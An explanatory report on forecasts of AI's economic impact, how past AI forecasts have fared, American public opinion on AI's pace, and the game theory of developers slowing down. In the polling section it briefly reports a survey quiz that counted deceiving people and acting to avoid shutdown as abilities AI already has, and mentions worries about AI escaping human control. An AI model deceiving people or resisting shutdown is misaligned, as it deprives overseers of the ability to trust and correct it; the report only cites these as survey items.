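People who expect faster change mostly accept that weak links exist. Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), includes them, but it uses one fixed number for how well AI's work can replace human work. Its 2034 date also assumes that no laws reserve jobs such as judging for people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and others in which, as in AI research, fast enough automation can overcome the bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, forecasts growth of at least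 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects earlier automation. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

The main question is how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks. Machines that do a task produce data that could help developers automate similar tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models this loop and finds explosive growth in the long run. In the model, automation can be fast at first, but it tends to concentrate in a core of industries that generate useful data for one another, and automating almost all tasks takes a long time. Physical tasks are the most obvious candidates to be automated last. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people still have work to do, even with unlimited computing power, if there is one essential physical task that machines cannot perform at any price.

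History favours the slower forecasts, though not conclusively. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed at around 2% throughout. But those computers needed people to tell them what to do at every step, and AI that can plan and carry out whole projects might remove that need.

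### The American economy in late 2026

So far, the official statistics show a healthy economy but not a transformed one. The output and productivity figures come from *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the unemployment figures from *The Employment Situation* (2026), both published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. All figures except those for unemployment and manufacturing cover businesses outside farming, which produce roughly three-quarters of GDP.

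| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | up 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| Output per hour since late 2019 | up 2.3% a year | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| Total output since late 2019 | up 2.7% a year | |
| Manufacturing output per hour since late 2019 | up 0.3% a year | 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| Workers' share of output | 52.7% | lowest since records began in 1947 |
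| Unemployment in November 2026 | 4.0% | 4.5% a year earlier |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only about as fast as its average since the Second World War. AI can't have caused the whole improvement, because the current period began three years before ChatGPT. In the most recent quarter, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. Early automation might look like this, but quarterly figures are noisy. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate for the same quarter that was more than a percentage point lower.

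The labour market does not yet show mass replacement of workers either. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Low unemployment is weak evidence against automation, though, because people who lose one kind of work may find another, as Maya's designers would if they became fitters. The fall in workers' share of output is consistent with machines doing more of the work, but most of the shift came before AI could do much office work. Capital's share of private business income had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, on Jones and Tonetti's figures.

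If robots were transforming physical work, manufacturing should be one of the first sectors where productivity rises. Output per hour in American factories instead fell slightly over the past year. Robots may be improving quickly in laboratories and pilot projects, but they have not yet made the sector as a whole more productive.

Adoption is harder to measure, because people can have access to AI without using it much. Narayanan's slides cite early estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Those estimates are now old. How to Think About Technology, a talk to historians in November 2026, described people taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*), but that is a general impression, and up-to-date figures on hours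 of use are still needed.

Economic growth over the next several years is the clearest test of which side is right. Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario projects growth of about 2% in 2030, and their fast scenario projects more than 6%. Several consecutive years of growth above 4%, unless the economy was recovering from a recession, would be hard to reconcile with a transformation that takes fifty years. Continued growth of 2% would support the slower view only if AI had meanwhile become able to do most remote work. If AI had stalled, slow growth would not show how fast a capable system spreads.

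### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

AI could spread faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Unlike a motor, it could help a company reorganise by writing the software that connects it to old systems, training the staff and planning the changes. People can also use it on computers and phones they already own. If established companies changed too slowly, new ones built around AI could take their customers.

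One small example shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their guide as evidence of slow adoption. Then GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything or change their habits. A more capable AI worker that fitted into an existing job might need even less adjustment from its employer.

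Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most stubborn obstacles lie outside AI, so improving its design won't remove them. A hospital needs to know who is liable when AI makes a mistake, and a power station takes years to build even with perfect plans. Other examples in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) include clinical trials, bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers.

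This reply is strongest for construction and medical trials, where physical processes take time. It is weaker for laws, since a government that fears falling behind could change them quickly. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want drug testing to become faster. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan accepts that the whole framework might fail, calling it correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Since that talk, METR has reported that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, but it has not reported that the effect has spread to the rest of the economy.

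If the slow view is right, society has more influence over AI's effects than over its invention. Hospitals, courts, employers and regulators each decide whether to let AI do a given job, and competing AI laboratories cannot make those decisions for them. But AI can harm an institution that has not adopted it. For example, a criminal could use AI to break into a bank's computers even if the bank does not use AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, because damage to one essential link can disable everything that depends on it.

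## How past forecasts have turned out

Many predictions about AI made since the 1950s can now be checked because their dates have passed, although forecasts of economic growth in 2060 cannot. The famous early predictions were far too optimistic. In the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated what models can do, but their cautious forecasts of AI's economic effects have so far proved right.

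### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That amounts to a forecast of HLMI by 1985. In the late 1950s, he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, but success on such well-defined problems turned out to be weak evidence of how soon machines could do ordinary work.

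A 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that AI experts' long-range predictions had been no more accurate than the public's, according to BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. The study also found that over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. A date that far off is still close enough to be exciting, but few people will remember the prediction by then.

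The dates forecast in large surveys have not receded in this way. The 2023 survey gave a date of 2047, but it would have given one after 2050 if researchers always thought AI was about thirty years away, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents did.

### Eighteen months of recent forecasts

The broadest recent check is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better over this short period but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, where it is often right to assume that little will change, and this habit may have made their AI forecasts worse.

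| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
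| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the first two tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, so the typical panellist's forecast was even less accurate. Todd's other forecasts were better. Todd predicted a six-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may prove too high. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three had outcomes within the stated range and the other two were much too slow.

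Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. Second, test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does going from 10% to 20%. If a model's score starts at 2% and its odds keep doubling, three doublings take it to 14% and three more take it to 57%. Someone who draws a straight line through the early scores will badly underestimate the later ones.

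Todd has a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. The review covers only questions that someone thought to ask, and many concerned tests that developers were working hard to pass. But the FrontierMath miss is too large for a slightly different choice of questions to explain.

Some forecasts in this period were too high. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. Hopes for wider abilities also faded that year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also make them better at messier work, where answers are hard to check. The new reasoning models were much better at mathematics,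 logic and programming, but the improvement spread far less than people had hoped.

### Company leaders

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records predictions as hits or misses, gives a much worse picture. By September 2026, it had settled five well-known forecasts, not all of them by company leaders, and listed only one as a hit, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

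The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because a prediction that comes true nine months late is a miss on the website but a fairly good forecast by Todd's rule. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Five cases are too few to prove much, but the one hit was about a mathematics exam, while three of the four misses were about AI doing people's jobs.

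*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported in 2025 that the vast majority of the LEAP panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. On the abilities that Todd could check, actual progress has so far been between the two groups' forecasts and closer to the leaders'. Nobody can score the warnings about superintelligence yet, because it has not arrived.

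### The mathematics forecasts

The largest known forecasting error was in mathematics. The seven Millennium Prize Problems are among the most famous in the field, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, about 250 researchers estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. The survey counted this as feasible once a leading laboratory could build such a system within a year if it chose to. Their pooled answer in 2023 was 27 years, or about 2050. AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents in all, and Todd reports a median of about 2054 for the same kind of problem. The expected date had apparently moved a few years later, even though reasoning models first appeared during that year.

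| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Be able to solve such a problem | Even odds by about 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solve such a problem | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Solve one or substantially help to | 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users, seen in June 2026 | Solve one alone, with a proof in a peer-reviewed journal | Even odds by December 2035 |
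| Todd | Solve one | 7% by December 2027 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the LEAP experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The Metaculus date comes from only 17 people. A few individuals expected much faster progress. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a prediction the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

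The most famous of the seven is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. It says that the zeta function equals zero only at points on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it improved a related result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that are on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Infinitely many of them could still lie off the line, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

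The next three months went as follows:

- In September, an OpenAI model solved a different Millennium problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the movement of fluids. It proved that the equations can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called this the second solution ever to one of the seven.
- In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts had already worked through.
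- On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, discovered, in words that Yates (2026) quotes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, while "working with Claude".

The proof is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read, but it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs had checked the proof itself. The communities certified the proof as correct.

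AI solved a Millennium problem about 28 years earlier than researchers' median forecast of about 2054, which they had made less than two years before. If a forecaster gives an event even odds of happening by 2054 and thinks the chance is the same every year, the chance of it happening in the first two years is about 5%, so this miss alone could be bad luck. But forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were also far off, which makes luck a poor explanation. The misses probably share a cause, though, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

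Researchers also misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks. In 2023 they thought AI was 17 years from being able to wire a new house, 19 from writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 from proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and 27 from solving a Millennium problem. AI solved a Millennium problem within three years but still cannot wire a house. They seem to have ranked the tasks by how hard they are for humans rather than by how easily a computer can check the answers. Todd made a related mistake, expecting a wider gap between problems with known answers, like those on FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

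The wording of a question can also keep it open after most people consider it settled. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so it might never count.

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought language models might be poorly suited to forecasting because they seemed bad at producing new insights. He dropped that objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) because models were now solving important open problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, so AI may help produce future forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

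### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it contains many numbers and dates. In February 2026, two of its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates the pace of actual progress on each measure relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. By July, with more data, they had raised it to about 0.75, and Todd cites a later range of 0.7 to 0.9.

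Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The qualitative predictions were mostly accurate, including one that AI agents for everyday errands would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find users.

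Some scores depend on which forecast is used for comparison and how the results are averaged. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, raised the February average to 0.75, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse guide.

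Progress at 65% to 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would delay the scenario's events by about 7 to 18 months. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and has AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, from December 2027 to July 2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

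The authors graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its result in a spreadsheet, and the 65% they gave themselves is not a flattering score. It is still good for a scenario that many people had considered absurdly fast. Most of the forecasts that Todd checked were further off, because they predicted slower progress than actually happened. However, the scenario's most important predictions are about 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

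### From two-year forecasts to fifty-year ones

Reviews like Todd's are biased toward finding that forecast dates were too late, because they check the dates soon after people gave them. An event in 2026 would prove a forecast of 2054 too late, but a forecast of 2030 can't be proved too early until 2030 has passed. Questions about a score on a fixed day, such as FrontierMath at the end of 2026, don't have this bias, and forecasters underestimated progress on those too.

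Even a real error in a two-year forecast may not carry over to a longer one. Ana, the hypothetical forecaster from the first section, expected TED-AI in 2034 and HLMI in 2046, with most of the gap due to robotics. If software improves twice as fast as she thought, TED-AI arrives in about 2030, but HLMI still arrives in 2046 unless better software also speeds up robotics. Simon wrongly treated progress on one kind of problem as progress on all of them.

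Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been little. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". AI was used for 5.7% of work tasks instead of the expected 4%, but that error is small compared with the one in mathematics, where a score was almost three times as high as predicted. The LEAP experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when they answered. If that forecast is also met years early, the case for a slow economic transformation will be much weaker.

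## What the public expects and wants

The public elects the governments that could speed up or slow down AI. Some commentators say the public believes society can choose whether AI becomes more powerful, and others say the public believes this is inevitable, but few polls test either belief directly. The polls that come closest suggest that most Americans expect very powerful AI to arrive, and that many of those who do want somebody to slow it down.

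### A later and smaller change

In spring 2026, members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2037 for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. The public also expected AI to have less impact by 2040 than the experts did. Its average forecast on the Technological Richter Scale was 7.25, closer to credit cards than to electricity, while the experts' was 8.06. The public's figure had risen by only 0.07 in nine months.

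The three groups hardly differed about the near future. The public expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and the other two groups expected about three and a half. The public's answers imply that the horizon will take more than ten years to grow from three hours to eight. At the slower of METR's recent trends, a doubling every 196 days, it would take about nine months. The experts' answers imply at least three years, so they also expected progress to slow sharply, though much less than the public did. Few people outside the field have heard of a time horizon, and many of the public's dates were probably guesses.

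*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was that sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences of its own, would arrive in five years. That would be 2028, nine years before the panel's date for AI finishing a day's programming. The two surveys sampled different people, but it is hard to imagine one view of AI that leads to both dates. Like the researchers whose answers moved by decades when the wording changed, most people seem to have no settled timeline. Still, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

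### How many people say "too fast"

Opinion about the present pace is much more consistent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds figures from the same poll. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center, and YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for *The Economist*.

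| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | |

The three polls' "too fast" figures do not show that opinion hardened in the spring and softened by the autumn, because Pew recorded 16% of its respondents as unsure and the other two polls recorded almost nobody as unsure. Among Pew's respondents who expressed an opinion, 75% said AI was advancing too quickly, the highest figure of the three. When YouGov asked about the pace again three weeks after its first poll, "about right" fell to 22%, but "too quickly" was no higher than 71% among Democrats, Republicans or independents. At least 6% must have given some other answer, presumably that they did not know.

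Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, however the question is worded. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. However, some of these people might say the same about almost anything. In Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*, from March 2026, 66% of Americans said AI development needed to slow down. When Ipsos had last asked about the world in general, 80% said it was changing too fast.

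About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This result is a weaker guide to views about pace, because a person could want AI to advance as fast as possible and still want people to be able to switch it off. Respondents may also have taken "human control" to be about jobs and bosses as much as runaway machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters who had to choose tended to worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, but it gives no percentages or sample size for that question.

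People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular remedy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for stopping it depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. In a 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 63% of respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. In a different survey two years later, only 30% of Americans said superhuman AI should never be developed, when they could instead choose to allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Many people who support a ban may want a delay until certain conditions are met.

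### Expecting it and opposing it

The 30% comes from Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which also has the most direct evidence on whether people think AI's advance can be prevented. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had a polling firm interview 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The poll asked about expert-level AI, which would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which would significantly exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

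| What respondents expect | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure | 10% | 11% |

Few Americans, then, expect society to decide against such systems. Even the 15% and 23% overstate the number who do, because "prevented" included cases where the technology itself falls short. Half of respondents thought companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

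Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. If 75% expect expert-level AI and about 65% want a pause, at least 40% of the sample must do both. Similarly, in the Ipsos poll, 66% said AI needed to slow down and 76% said people needed to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have said both.

People in this overlap may believe that AI will become more powerful but that governments can affect when, as several forecasters do. Or they may favour a pause without expecting one. The two views have very different political consequences, but these polls cannot separate them, because respondents were asked what will happen, not what could happen. Someone who thinks Congress could stop AI tomorrow but never will would give the same answer as someone who thinks nobody could stop it.

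Two people whom the Associated Press interviewed for its article on the AP-NORC poll are closer to the opposing beliefs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that AI will take his job, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He may mean only that he has no influence himself, which is true even if a government has a lot of influence. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, objected to the argument about China that "they're doing it, so we have to do it", and blamed the president for not regulating the companies.

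The Future of Life Institute's survey also has faults. Before answering, respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working to develop expert-level AI, which makes its arrival sound likely. They also read that critics warned of significant risks, which may have raised support for a pause. Some respondents seem to have agreed with whatever the interviewer proposed. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some of them must have supported both. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) nevertheless calls the results "a clear mandate" for policymakers.

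People who scored well on a quiz about AI's present abilities were more likely than those who scored badly to expect expert-level AI (86% to 59%) and to oppose developing it under current conditions (71% to 45%). Two of the abilities that counted as correct answers were deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes AI can do those things already has a reason for caution, so the results don't necessarily show that learning about AI makes people more fatalistic and more cautious.

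### How researchers compare

AI researchers are also divided on whether AGI is inevitable. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 of them, in which 51% agreed that it is, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey did not define AGI or give a date for it, so a researcher who expects it next year and one who expects it in 2150 could both agree. The answers are also from June and July 2024, before the first reasoning models, and only 7.6% of the people contacted took part.

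The public seems more confident that expert-level AI will be developed than researchers were that AGI is inevitable. But "inevitable" is a stronger word than "will be developed", and the public answered more than a year later.

The researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Some may see no point in delaying what is bound to come, while others may find it comfortable to believe that a technology they like cannot be stopped. Enthusiasm about what AI can do could also lead to both opinions. But a large group of Americans expects powerful AI and supports a pause, so believing it will come doesn't require wanting it quickly.

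O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 1.6% of the answers mentioned speed. Pollsters who ask directly whether AI is moving too fast are suggesting the worry themselves, and the public might not mention speed often either if asked an open question. This suggests that pace is seldom the first concern that comes to mind, though the opinions people give pollsters can still be sincere.

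### Whom people would put in charge

A society that wants to set the pace of AI needs an institution with the authority to do it, and Americans trust few of the institutions that might. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party.

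Some of this distrust depends on who is in power. Democrats used to be less sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, and are now more sceptical. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. The parties were much closer on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

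Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI is developed, with technology companies fourth. Of the top three, only national regulators could compel companies to act, and Americans disagree about how those regulators should work. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third did not know. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans preferring to act alone. About half of American voters would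 therefore have doubts about an international agreement as a way to slow AI, even though most of them support slowing it.

In a Pew Research Center report (2025), a majority of respondents also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which may be easier to arrange than control over how it is developed.

### Opinion in other countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where people were more pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and online disinformation than in most of the 32 countries surveyed for Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using earlier Ipsos data from 30 countries, found that in many of them the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. Ipsos (2026) also found more nervousness about AI in every country than five years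 earlier, but almost all of the increase came in the first year, as ChatGPT was becoming widely available.

In a 2023 official survey, 28% of the British public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compare this with their own survey of researchers, of whom 9% agreed. These figures don't measure how fast people want AI to arrive, since someone who expects it to do more good than harm could still want it to come slowly.

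Comparable polls on whether AI is developing too fast are hard to find for China, the country whose restraint would matter most to an American slowdown. Americans who say that the Chinese public wants to race, or that it would welcome a pause, therefore have little evidence. Even a clear majority in China might have little effect on policy, because the Chinese government depends less on voters than the American government does.

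### Wanting a slowdown and paying for one

Suppose Elena thinks AI is moving too fast but doesn't expect anyone to slow it down, because she trusts neither party. She would oppose a slowdown if it shrank her pension or delayed a drug her father needs. She would then favor a slowdown in a poll about the pace of AI, predict none in a poll about the future, and vote against one in a referendum that spelled out those effects.

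Some polls do mention a downside to slowing AI development. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. But the only alternative was to develop it quickly and accept mistakes, which few people would want to do. The delay was also vague. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so support for going slowly might fall if the question specified a disease whose cure would be delayed and by how many years.

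Many respondents also know little about the subject. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much they felt they knew about AI, 53% answered "just some" or "hardly anything". Small changes in a question can have large effects on such people's answers. In Pew's survey, only 16% of adults expected AI's effect on society over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public in the spring wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Pew let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, or that they were unsure, and 44% did so. The panel's members may also have become more interested in AI, or more optimistic about it, after months of answering questions.

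Other questions are ambiguous. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", and 43% expected a negative one. Some of them may have meant that America would fall behind, which is a reason to speed up AI development, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous, which is a reason to slow it down.

Annenberg's two surveys also allow a test of how firmly people hold their opinions, because 1,241 adults answered both, about four months apart. A correlation of 1 between their two sets of answers would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. For AI's expected effect on the country, the correlation was 0.64. That is lower than firm convictions would be expected to produce, but the correlation for how often people used AI, a more factual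 question, was only 0.66. Opinion across the whole population changes even less than individual answers do. The Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier, although the technology had changed greatly in between.

Opinion about data centres, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI, has moved much faster. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Over the same four months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, which could be due to chance. The opposition may have little to do with the pace of AI, since 38% of Americans expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs. But residents can object to a data centre through their local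 council, and they have no similar local way to object to a frontier model. If one county refuses a data centre, the company can try another, so local opposition would slow AI only if it spread to most of the places where companies could build.

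## Why a shared wish to slow down can fail

A developer that slows down, like a county that refuses a data centre, may only leave the work to others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower frontier development, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Each could sincerely want a slowdown and still keep going at full speed, because what a company gains by slowing depends on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, helps explain when a shared wish to slow down leads to a slowdown.

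### Two developers

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to slow down or race. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 3 each | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| Alder races | Alder 4, Birch 0 | 1 each |

If Birch slows, Alder gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is better for Alder whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because even a developer that fully trusts its rival to slow down does better by racing.

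Now suppose a developer racing alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because hasty development is dangerous even for the winner. If one developer slows, the other now does better by slowing too, so mutual slowing is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that slows alone still gets 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

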